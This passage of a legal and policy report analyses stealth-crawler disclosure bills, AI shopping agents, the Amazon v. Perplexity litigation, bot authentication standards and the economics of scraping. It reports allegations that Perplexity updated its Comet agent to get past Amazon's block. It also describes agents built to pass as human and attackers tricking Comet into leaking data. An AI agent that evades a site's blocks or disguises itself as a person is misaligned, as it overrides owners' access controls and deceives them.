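The source doesn't have to be based in New York. A London newspaper with 1,000 monthly readers in the state could qualify, but a village news site with 900 would not. Online shops and discussion sites such as Reddit would probably fail the journalism test. The bill originally covered only print and digital publications, but an amendment added television and radio.

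A crawler's operator can't see how many New Yorkers read a site. To be safe, it would have to disclose its identity and purpose to any site that might count as news, so New York's bill could affect crawling far beyond the state.

### What a crawler must disclose

The House bill refers to disclosure only in its definition of a stealth bot. New York's bill has a separate section under which a crawler "shall disclose its identity and purpose" before or when it accesses a covered news source. The user-agent string must name the software, its version and the company behind it. Perplexity's string, which contains "Perplexity-User/1.0", would probably meet this requirement.

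The duty to disclose the purpose is harder to meet. The House bill requires operators to disclose "proposed" uses, but New York's requires them to disclose everything the content "could be used for". Read literally, New York's wording would require a search company to list model training even if it had no plans to train a model. A court might limit the duty to realistic uses. Until then, cautious operators would list every possible use, and publishers would learn little from identical lists. PPC Land notes that companies could challenge the requirement in court as too vague or practically impossible to meet.

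Failing to disclose probably isn't punishable on its own. The attorney general can sue over acts that the bill declares unlawful, and the only act it calls a violation is deploying a stealth crawler in a harmful way. The attorney general could argue that breaking a legal duty is necessarily unlawful. The bill's history gives that argument some support, since the first version had no separate duty to disclose and, like the House bill, put disclosure in the definition.

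### Harm and penalties

An operator violates New York's bill by deploying a stealth crawler in a way that would burden a covered source's operation or cause a news source economic harm. Yet once a court finds a violation, the state doesn't need to prove that anyone "has been injured". According to PPC Land, this makes enforcement considerably easier. The two provisions are somewhat in tension, but they most naturally mean that the state must show that the crawler's conduct would cause harm, but not that a particular publisher lost money.

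"Economic harm" could cover cases that the House bill's burden rule might miss. Suppose again that a scraping firm copies 10,000 news articles for an AI company, too slowly to strain the newspaper's server. If the newspaper would otherwise have sold a licence, it has lost money, and the scraping firm could be liable.

New York's prohibition would be harder to apply to the AI company. It covers an operator that deploys a crawler but, unlike the House bill, doesn't mention directing a bot or causing its deployment. Because the definition of "operator" includes affiliates, subsidiaries and owners, an AI company might not avoid the prohibition by using its own subsidiary, but it might by hiring an independent firm.

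New York's bill doesn't require intent. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects in its *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026) that the bill also lacks a knowledge requirement. The group argues that the bill's broad definitions would cover routine activities such as search indexing and cybersecurity scanning.

New York's bill sets a maximum penalty of $15,000 a day for each violation. Both it and the House bill leave courts to decide how to count violations. If a court treated a 30-day scraping campaign against one newspaper as a single violation, the maximum would be $450,000 in New York, more than eight times the $53,000 under the House bill. If it counted each newspaper separately, scraping 500 of them for a month could cost up to $225 million in New York and $26.5 million under the House bill.

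### Can publishers sue?

Reports on the New York bill disagree about whether publishers could sue. Diane Kennedy, who heads the New York News Publishers Association, says in News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation* that the bill creates "a meaningful private right of action". RBR's *Empire State OKs Legislation Protecting Radio, TV From AI Bots* repeats this as fact. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that news organisations could seek an injunction and damages. But Martinez and colleagues, of the law firm ZwillGen, say only the attorney general could sue.

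ZwillGen is right about the final text, and an amendment explains the conflict. The first version, which the New York State Senate printed on 16 April, let publishers sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual loss or $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater. It gave the attorney general no role.

The version of the New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) introduced on 8 May gave enforcement to the attorney general. The Senate amended its bill on 12 May, according to FastDemocracy's *S 9934* (2026), and the amended text does not give publishers a right to sue. Kennedy's June statement therefore described a provision that legislators had already removed. Tobitt quotes the phrase "covered news site", which appears in the first version but not the final one.

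New York courts sometimes infer a right to sue from a law that doesn't mention one. They would be unlikely to do so here, because legislators considered that right and deleted it.

### Subpoenas before a lawsuit

The amendment kept a different power for publishers. A publisher that finds an unidentified crawler in its logs could ask a court clerk for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The clerk would have to sign it within a reasonable time. The publisher would then deliver it to a "service provider", a company that carries or routes internet traffic without changing the content. That company would have to preserve any relevant evidence and hand over any information it had that could identify the crawler's operator.

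The procedure closely resembles one in the DMCA, which lets copyright owners get subpoenas from federal court clerks to identify alleged infringers. But the DMCA requires copyright owners to swear that they will use the information only to protect their copyright, and New York's bill doesn't. Martinez and colleagues point out that a publisher could use the operator's name to demand that the operator stop, or to sue under another law. Publishers wouldn't have to show any misconduct first, which is one reason EFF and other groups have urged Hochul to veto the bill.

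The subpoenas would work best against operators that make little effort to hide. If a crawler runs on a rented server, the hosting company usually knows its customer, though it might dispute that it counts as a service provider. If the crawler uses a residential proxy, the IP address leads to a household's broadband company. A subpoena to that company could identify a family whose television had been hijacked, not the bot's operator. The publisher would then have to work out which proxy network had used the television and get another subpoena, which a proxy company abroad might ignore.

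### What Hochul has done

A six-month wait is normal in New York. The governor usually has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after the legislature formally delivers it, which may be months after the vote. In June, Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted that Governor Hochul would wait until after the November election and that the bill would probably change before she signed it.

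*Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that Hochul finished work on a batch of 61 bills on 23 November, signing 40 and vetoing 21. Lawmakers had agreed to amend at least five of the new laws next year in return for her approval. As of 5 December, there were no reports that she had signed or vetoed the crawler bill. A similar deal could still narrow it, for instance by limiting the uses a crawler must disclose.

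One of Hochul's vetoes suggests that the crawler bill's 60-to-1 vote doesn't guarantee her signature. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, describes a bill that also passed almost unanimously and would have made generative AI services warn users that answers might be wrong. Hochul called its approach "inflexible" and thought it might violate free speech protections, partly because it covered artistic content. NetChoice had opposed that bill too. The crawler bill also requires disclosure, but to website owners rather than to an AI service's users, so her objection would apply less directly.

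Under the final text, New York's bill takes effect 90 days after becoming law, though Clark Hill gives the delay as 180 days. If Hochul signed it on 31 December, it would take effect on 31 March 2027.

### How the two laws would work together

| | House bill | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | All websites, digital platforms and online services | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York that pass the other tests |
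| Duty | No general duty to disclose; bans harmful use of undeclared bots and posing as a person for generative AI | Disclose the software, version, company and all possible uses |
| Harm | Likely burden on technical or commercial operation; none needed for the disguise rule | Burden on operation or other economic harm |
| Intent | Only for the disguise rule | Not required |
| Enforcer | FTC and state officials | New York attorney general |
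| Maximum penalty | $53,000 per violation | $15,000 a day per violation |
| Subpoenas for publishers | None | Yes, before any lawsuit |
| Takes effect | 180 days after enactment | 90th day after becoming law |

If both bills became law, operators would have to comply with both, because the House bill leaves state law intact. A bot called "NewsFetcher/1.0" that stated its planned use might satisfy the House bill. On a news site covered by New York's bill, it would also have to disclose the company's name and any other uses the content could serve. A company could run a separate crawler for news sites that discloses more, but making the fuller disclosure everywhere would probably be simpler.

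If a disguised scraper overloaded a Buffalo newspaper's website, the publisher could use a New York subpoena to identify the operator and give the name to the FTC. The FTC could then seek federal penalties while New York's attorney general sought state penalties for the same visits. The federal draft would not prevent this, because its limit on state suits during an FTC case applies only to suits under the federal law.

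Congress could create the single national standard that the News/Media Alliance describes only by overriding state laws, including the New York bill that the Alliance welcomed. PPC Land notes that the White House urged Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws. Even if Congress did so, the New York bill might still stand, because it applies to crawlers whether or not they use AI.

New York's law would also be easier to challenge in court than a federal one, because the Copyright Act can override state laws that regulate copying, as it did with X Corp.'s contract claims against Bright Data. New York could argue that its law punishes undisclosed access, which copyright law doesn't regulate. That argument would be weaker if the only economic harm were a lost licence fee, because the state would then be suing over much the same loss as a copyright owner would.

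### Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah

Stan reports that Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have proposed similar rules, but doesn't identify the bills, their sponsors or what they would require. The proposals may be much broader AI transparency measures rather than copies of New York's bill.

None of the five states appears to have passed a stealth bot law before New York's legislature acted, because the News/Media Alliance calls New York's bill the first in the nation. The 2026 regular sessions in Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had ended by then, and Texas holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Supporters in all five states would have to start again when new sessions open in January 2027.

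### The UK bill

In the UK, Conservative MP Damian Hinds has introduced a bill that would make bot operators register. The *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would cover operators of "specified" software and also place duties on them, including when they access other people's online material. According to Tobitt, Hinds is drafting it with the News Media Association, the British news publishers' trade body. He says operators would have to tell websites who they are and what they will do with the content they take.

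Hinds wants to help all British website owners, including online retailers, so his bill is closer in scope to the House bill than to New York's. A register could also help publishers that know only a bot's name identify the company behind it, which they would need to do before sending it an invoice. Tobitt reports that some publishers have begun adding "search-only" contracts to their websites' terms so that they can try to invoice scrapers for each article.

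The bill has a poor chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills get little debating time. In June, the UK Parliament listed it as being at second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles. Tobitt considers it unlikely to become law without government support, and Out-Law's *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues* also calls that support central to its progress. Tobitt adds that the bill could still influence other legislation.

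### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has focused on making AI companies respect a website's refusal to be copied. EU copyright law lets companies copy online works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit that their crawlers, including those other firms run for them, will read and follow robots.txt when collecting training data. They also agree to publish information about their crawlers and not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls.

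A crawler that identifies itself, states its purposes and then ignores robots.txt would violate neither the House bill nor New York's. A company that signed the copyright chapter would break its commitment if it used such a crawler to gather training data. But the commitment doesn't clearly cover a bot that fetches a page to answer a user's question. OpenAI has signed the code but says robots.txt may not apply to those visits.

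Anthropic and Google also signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no promise about robots.txt. The AI Act's copyright duty still applies to Meta and xAI, but they can choose another way to meet it. The robots.txt commitment wouldn't cover an independent scraping firm that copies articles first and looks for buyers later, because it isn't crawling on a signatory's behalf.

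## Would it cover AI agents that browse for a user?

An AI agent that shops, books travel or reads for someone is a bot under the House bill, because the definition names "AI agent" as an example. Agents are a hard case because a person requests the task but software visits the sites. To find someone a pair of shoes, an agent might load 30 pages, which that person could have loaded by hand.

Some agents run on their developers' servers, so their requests come from a company's network, which may lead a site to suspect automation. Others run in a browser on the user's own computer. Their requests come from the user's home IP address and carry the user's login, so they look ordinary even without a residential proxy. If a user picked a pair of shoes and let the agent pay, the shop's log would show a single visit by one customer.

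### How agents identify themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have given their agents names, and a site can set rules for those agents as long as they send their names. Perplexity lists no name for an agent, and Amazon says Perplexity's browser, Comet, identifies itself as Google Chrome.

Amazon has a similar complaint about Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

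A browser that sends Chrome's user-agent string isn't necessarily disguising itself. Perplexity built Comet on the same open-source code as Chrome, and the string identifies the browser that will display the page, not who is clicking. To disclose an agent, the browser would have to change the string or add another header when the agent takes over, then reverse the change when the user takes back control.

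### What Comet did on Amazon

Amazon and Perplexity were in dispute before Comet existed. In November 2024, a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), its lawyer's October 2025 letter, says that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms.

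Perplexity released Comet in 2025. It works like Chrome but includes an optional agent, the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), explains what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser.
2. It sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
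3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon therefore receives requests only from its customer's computer.

Amazon noticed the Assistant in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. On 19 August, Amazon blocked Comet from customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past the block, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and sued in November.

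### The arguments and the rulings

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and its California equivalent. It argued that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts after Amazon told it to stay out. In the complaint, Amazon compared this to a break-in by "code rather than a lockpick" (extract in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025).

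Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and also restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that identified itself would still have had no permission to log in and buy anything.

Perplexity replied in a blog post called "Bullying is not innovation". According to Search Engine Journal, it argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user and so may enter the user's own accounts. In court, Perplexity also compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's computers.

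On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Two appeals judges suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit threw the order out on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, reasoned that the customer accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers send instructions but never connect to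 Amazon's.

Smith also relied on the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might have made ordinary shoppers criminally liable as accomplices to Perplexity's access.

The court decided only that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to decide Perplexity's argument that a customer's permission is enough. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an earlier Ninth Circuit case, suggests that it may not be. Users had let another company send messages through their Facebook accounts, but the court still held that company liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished the case partly because the earlier judges had assumed access without discussing it.

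The ruling may not help agents that run on their developers' servers, because those do connect to the shop's servers. Smith also left open claims under other areas of law and noted that Amazon could still set terms for its customers.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that site owners must be able to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex (2026). A software trade group supported the request, saying the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

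On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin reports that it also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. This accusation could also affect the hacking claim, because Smith's ruling doesn't cover a case in which new evidence shows that Perplexity had more control over the Assistant. As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the amended complaint, so no court order keeps Comet off Amazon.

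### One purchase, three agents

The House bill would avoid the question that decided the appeal, because neither its burden rule nor its disguise rule requires the defendant's own computers to have connected to the site. Liability would depend on who deployed, directed or caused the deployment of a stealth bot under the burden rule, and on who made a bot look human under the disguise rule.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $100. The agent loads 30 pages of an online shop, compares the shoes and pays through the shopper's account. It could do this in three ways:

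- A declared agent sends its name and states that a language model will use the pages to make a purchase for a customer.
- A silent agent works in an unmodified browser, which sends its usual string and doesn't mention the agent.
- A disguised agent sends false browser details and imitates human typing and mouse movements to get past the shop's bot detection.

| Agent | Is it a stealth bot? | Burden rule | Disguise rule |
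|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | No | No violation | No violation |
| Silent | Yes | Probably no violation for one purchase | Depends on whether silence is intentional concealment |
| Disguised | Yes | Probably no violation for one purchase | Violation |

The developer of the disguised agent would violate the disguise rule even if the shop gained a sale and lost nothing, because the rule doesn't require harm. Most such agents run on a language model, so the rule's link to generative AI would rarely be in doubt.

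Thirty page loads wouldn't burden a shop's servers, but if a million customers used the same agent, it would load 30 million pages, and a court might count all of them against the developer. The shop could also claim a commercial burden. Amazon says it spent heavily on tracing and blocking Comet, then on doing both again after the update. If such spending counts, a shop could create the burden itself by deciding to keep agents out. A court should be wary of such a claim where the agent does nothing a customer couldn't do.

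### Is silence concealment?

The disguise rule applies to someone who "intentionally" conceals a bot's nature so that it appears human. The developer of an agent that doesn't identify itself could argue that they concealed nothing and only left the browser's normal settings in place. Courts often treat silence as concealment only when someone had a duty to speak, and the bill creates no general duty to disclose.

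The FTC could answer that "conceal" must cover more than "misrepresent", which appears beside it in the bill. A developer might leave out the agent's name so that shops won't notice the agent, which would be a deliberate choice to let it pass for a person.

The developer's argument is stronger if it never considered whether its agent should identify itself, and much weaker once a site has asked the agent to do so. If Perplexity updated Comet to get past Amazon's block, as Amazon alleges, a court could easily infer that the company meant to hide the agent. Smith notes that the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the agent's user-agent string after the block. The court didn't resolve this dispute, which could decide the case under the House bill.

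Perplexity couldn't rely on Amazon already knowing about Comet. The bill requires disclosure when the bot requests access, so advertising the agent or discussing it with the shop's managers wouldn't be enough.

### The user, the developer or both?

Both could be liable under the burden rule. A shopper who tells an agent to buy shoes "directs" it in the ordinary sense of the word, and the rule doesn't require the shopper to know what the browser's headers contain. But one purchase is too small to be a burden. A user who has an agent check a sold-out games console every second, or 86,400 times a day, would be at more risk.

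The burden rule covers anyone who deploys a stealth bot or causes its deployment. The developer of an agent like Comet might use the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to argue that only the user deployed the tool, but a company that supplies the agent and sends it instructions at each step fits the "cause" wording fairly well. Brown sees the bill's "direct" and "cause" wording as an attempt to address how AI agents behave, and gives Amazon's dispute with Perplexity as an example.

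Under the disguise rule, usually only the developer would be liable, because it decides how the agent presents itself. A shopper who doesn't know about the disguise hasn't intended it. That would change if the shopper switched on a setting meant to make the agent look human.

The Ninth Circuit's concern about turning shoppers into criminals wouldn't apply to the House bill, which has only civil penalties. A court would therefore have less reason to read unclear wording in the developer's favour. Still, the maximum penalty of $53,000 is very large for a shopper, and the bill contains no exception for individuals.

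### Why shops want to know

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says deal openly with the restaurants and airlines they sell for. It argues that an agent may choose a worse price or delivery option than a customer would. Comet, for example, doesn't offer to add an item to an upcoming delivery, even though that could save a trip.

Security is a better reason for disclosure. Kaba cites reports that attackers could trick Comet's agent into handing over data or entering details on fraudulent sites. A shop that knows an agent is acting could ask the customer to confirm an expensive order. But the appeals court found Amazon's evidence limited. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

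Publishers want disclosure partly because an agent can use a subscriber's login to read paywalled articles, and the newspaper can't easily tell whether the agent or the subscriber read them. The News/Media Alliance, which campaigns for the House bill, also filed a brief in the Amazon case.

Amazon detected both Comet and Muse without their help. The *FP-Agent* study suggests that a small shop relying on a commercial detector would probably have more trouble.

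### Why developers fear disclosure

Developers can reasonably expect sites to block agents that identify themselves. Modern Retail (2025) reports that by November 2025, Amazon's robots.txt barred ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, two OpenAI bots that identify themselves. Amazon had added wording in July 2025 to keep out Google's shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools*.

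Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" customers with advertising, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable shoes skips the sponsored products a person would see while browsing. Keeping competitors out can benefit Amazon even if its security concern is real.

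The House bill wouldn't limit how a site uses the information that agents disclose. Amazon could require every agent to identify itself and then admit only its own assistant, Rufus. If another company's declared agent ignored the refusal, Amazon would have to block it or rely on contract law. The bill would help Amazon only if the developer then hid the agent's identity to regain access.

Congress could instead require agents to disclose that they are software acting for a customer, but not who developed them. A shop could still add security checks or refuse all outside agents, but it couldn't single out one competitor's agent as easily.

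Exempting every visit a user requests would better protect shoppers and developers, but it would also exempt chatbots that fetch news articles to answer questions. Publishers would be unlikely to accept this because it would exempt ChatGPT-User's visits to pages their robots.txt files disallow.

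## Would a disclosure rule stop disguised bots?

The bill's supporters expect that once bots disclose their names and purposes, publishers will admit some and block the rest, AI companies will pay for access, and server load will fall. Amelia Binder of Axel Springer told AdExchanger that the bill is "a first important step" towards transparency and licensing deals. A disclosure rule could work for companies with a product and a reputation to protect, but it probably won't work for the anonymous scrapers that publishers complain about most.

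### Checking a bot's name

The House bill refers to a "valid and accurate" user-agent string, but a publisher can't tell from the string alone whether it is accurate.

The older way to check is to look up a bot's IP address on its operator's published list. This is harder for small operators, which usually rent servers whose addresses belong to a cloud company. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that dedicated addresses are expensive, take specialist knowledge to set up, and may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

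Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. They are writing an alternative, Web Bot Auth, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that published the robots.txt standard. The bot's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private one secret and publishes the other on its own website. The bot then signs its requests with the private key. If a bot run from newsfetcher.example asked a newspaper for an article, the request might look like this (the dots replace long strings of characters):

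```
GET /news/flood-report HTTP/1.1
Host: paper.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://newsfetcher.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:...:
```

The newspaper's server checks the request in four steps:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent line, which gives the website where the operator publishes its keys.
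2. It downloads the keys from a standard location on that site and stores them for later requests.
3. It picks out the key that matches the "keyid".
4. It uses that key to check the signature, which covers the newspaper's name, the page's path, the Signature-Agent line and the two times.

The check would fail if someone changed any of those details. The times are five minutes apart, so a thief who copied the signature could reuse it only briefly, and only for that page. The draft standard lets operators leave out the path. A thief could then request any page on the newspaper's site until the signature expired.

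A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at newsfetcher.example. It doesn't prove who runs that website or whether they are honest. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon the address and start again with another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They designed the system for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A missing signature doesn't prove that the sender is a bot, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests.

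Web Bot Auth isn't a standard yet. According to *web-bot-auth*, a blog guide to the system, the IETF group planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. Meunier and Major's draft became an official document of the group only on 1 September. Some large networks already support Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare checks signatures, according to the same guide, and Akamai lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block bots that it has verified this way. Many websites can therefore use the system, but this doesn't show how many bots sign their requests.

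Neither the House bill nor New York's requires signatures or address lists, so a small newspaper might still mistake an impostor for OpenAI's bot. Congress could fix this by requiring bots to identify themselves in a way that sites can verify, without naming a technology that may soon be out of date.

### Stating a purpose

A user-agent string consists of product names, version numbers and short comments, with no field for a bot's purpose. Operators would each describe their purposes in their own words, and servers can't sort free text reliably. Servers need a short list of labels that every operator uses in the same way. The lack of such a list may be a bigger problem than length. Martinez and colleagues doubt that the string can hold everything New York's bill would require, but servers commonly accept headers of several thousand characters, which is plenty for "search indexing and model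 training".

The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes that operators publish a machine-readable file giving a bot's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. But the file describes the bot as a whole. If a company used one bot for both search and training, the file would list both purposes, and a publisher still couldn't tell which one a particular visit served.

Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, proposes stating the purpose in each request. An AI service fetching a page to answer a question would send this header and sign it along with the rest:

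`Access-Intent: purpose="agent", use="reference"`

The website would publish its terms in a matching file. In Chowdhury's example, the site lets search crawlers read articles for free but charges crawlers that collect training data $0.002 per request. In tests, the software's check added less than a millisecond to each request. A header like this would fit the House bill well, but for now it is one independent researcher's proposal.

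A company can state a false purpose in any disclosure format. As Chowdhury points out, a signature shows who made a declaration but not what happens to the text afterwards. A publisher has reason to be suspicious if a company declares its purpose as "search" and never sends any readers, but may never find out if the company also trains a model on the articles.

### Telling bots what they may do

The IETF is also working on messages in the other direction, from websites to bots. Robots.txt can tell a bot which pages to avoid, but not which uses of a page the owner objects to. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define labels for this. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data would write:

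`train-ai=n, search=y`

The August 2026 draft has only two labels. "Search" covers services that direct people to the original page, but not summaries written from it. "Train-ai" covers changing what a generative model has learned. Neither label covers fetching an article so that a chatbot can answer a question, so publishers have no label for objecting to these visits, which are growing while training crawls decline.

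Agreement has been hard to reach. The group started in January 2025 and planned to finish that summer. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes an unexpected response when the group asked for final comments in September. The group then postponed its deadline by a year, to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The IETF minutes show that it had removed many of the disputed terms by March 2026, but the August draft carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

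Following these preferences would also be voluntary. Keller and Thomson write that the preferences "are not a security mechanism" and that the vocabulary doesn't ensure anyone follows them. The House bill wouldn't change that. But bots could use the same labels to declare their purposes, so a server could check those purposes against what the site allows.

### Would operators tell the truth?

Once a bot identifies itself, a site can block it with one rule. Cloudflare, whose network handles more than 20% of websites, scheduled a stricter default for 15 September 2026. Chowdhury reports that on newly added sites, Cloudflare would block declared training bots and AI agents from pages with advertising unless the owner chose otherwise. Cloudflare would also treat a bot with several purposes according to the most restricted one. A company that truthfully declared "search and training" would therefore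 lose access to pages it could read by declaring only "search".

Disclosure can bring benefits too. A site might let verified bots skip its tests for suspicious visitors or buy access to paid articles. But an operator that expects a refusal has a reason to hide, and a law has to make hiding more expensive than being honest. The comparison is:

**Expected cost of disguise = cost of scraping + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)**

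Suppose an operator wants 10,000 articles from one newspaper over 30 days. A scraping vendor might charge $225, as in the earlier example. The table shows how much the operator could pay the newspaper per article before a disguised bot became cheaper, assuming the House bill's maximum penalty.

| Chance of a penalty | Expected cost if the month counts as one violation | Break-even price per article | Expected cost if each day counts | Break-even price per article |
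|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $225 | 2¢ | $225 | 2¢ |
| 1% | $755 | 8¢ | $16,125 | $1.61 |
| 10% | $5,525 | 55¢ | $159,225 | $15.92 |

The FTC has brought six cases in almost ten years under the ticket bot law, so an ordinary scraper's chance of a penalty is probably well below 1%. For an operator abroad with no American assets, the expected penalty is close to zero. The bill would therefore barely change the incentive to disguise bots.

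A well-known AI company would risk more by disguising its bots. The FTC can easily find it, it can pay a penalty in full, and a finding that it posed as human readers could hurt it in copyright cases and in negotiations with publishers. Even a small chance of such a finding might outweigh the value of 10,000 articles. The bill would therefore put the most pressure on companies that are easy to find, many of which already name their bots.

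Danielle Coffey argues in AdExchanger that steep penalties, together with active monitoring by websites and enforcers, would deter scrapers. Better detection would make penalties more likely and scraping more expensive. If a site stopped half of a scraper's requests and the operator paid for every attempt, the $225 job would cost about $450.

But the scrapers have an advantage. Toshit Panigrahi, who runs TollBit, says in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* that cost and delays limit most sites to one security provider, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools. TollBit sells an alternative to such defences, so he has an interest in calling them weak. His point is still plausible, since a scraper needs only one tool that works.

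### Would AI companies pay?

Some AI companies already pay publishers without any disclosure law. Rob Kelly compiled a list of 99 deals and finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Rijo reports that direct deals can be worth up to $50 million a year but go mostly to the largest publishers (*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, 2026).

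At the other end of the market, a page can sell for a tenth of a cent. At that rate, a local paper would earn $1,000 from selling a million page visits, and would have to sell 50 billion to earn $50 million.

At a tenth of a cent each, the 10,000 articles in the example would cost $10, compared with $225 for disguised scraping. An operator that could buy at that price would have no financial reason to hide. Disguise makes more sense when a publisher refuses to sell or charges much more. Disguised scraping also limits what publishers can charge, because few buyers will pay 50 cents for an article that a scraper can deliver for about two cents. If the bill made scraping riskier, publishers could raise their prices, but only by as much as the added risk allowed.

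Small publishers can't easily negotiate their own deals. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) argues that bulk licences don't scale to the many small sites and put the same price on valuable technical documentation as on commodity news. It favours charging for each visit, which Cloudflare began testing in July 2025 with Pay Per Crawl. When a declared bot asks for a page, the server can reply with code 402 ("payment required") and a price. If the operator agrees to pay, the bot gets the page and Cloudflare handles the payment.

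PPC Land reports that Time magazine takes both steps publishers have in mind, blocking all AI bots by default and sending approved operators through TollBit's marketplace. This system works only if bots identify themselves, so it is the best case for the supporters' argument.

But a year after launching Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare decided that crawls were a poor measure of value. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter* that one fetch can serve thousands of answers or none. Cloudflare is now testing Pay Per Use, which is meant to pay publishers when their content contributes to answers. One partner, the search company Ceramic, supplies excerpts to AI models and records whose text it sent. Digiday reports that the publisher gets paid whether or not the answer cites it. The rates are still at the pilot stage.

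Pay Per Use pays for the uses that buyers report, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026), so it relies on their honesty even when bots disclose who they are. A bot could identify itself truthfully when it visits a site, and the company behind it could still underreport how often it used the article. To check those reports, the publisher would need a contract with a right to inspect the company's records, which the House bill doesn't provide.

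Google has started paying some publishers too. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that Google has been quietly expanding the program and that some critics doubt its value. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*, finds that Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft differ in how they pay, how much control they give site owners and what they report to them. Google's crawler already identifies itself, so Google's payments can't be attributed to a disclosure law.

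The deals also don't seem to bring readers back. According to TollBit data reported by Digiday, the click-through rate from AI tools to publishers with licensing deals fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth. AI scraping across TollBit's sites grew by 29% in the third quarter and 20% in the fourth. That growth gives no sign that deals reduce the number of bots, though it doesn't prove that licensing has failed, since it probably includes visits from companies that had paid.

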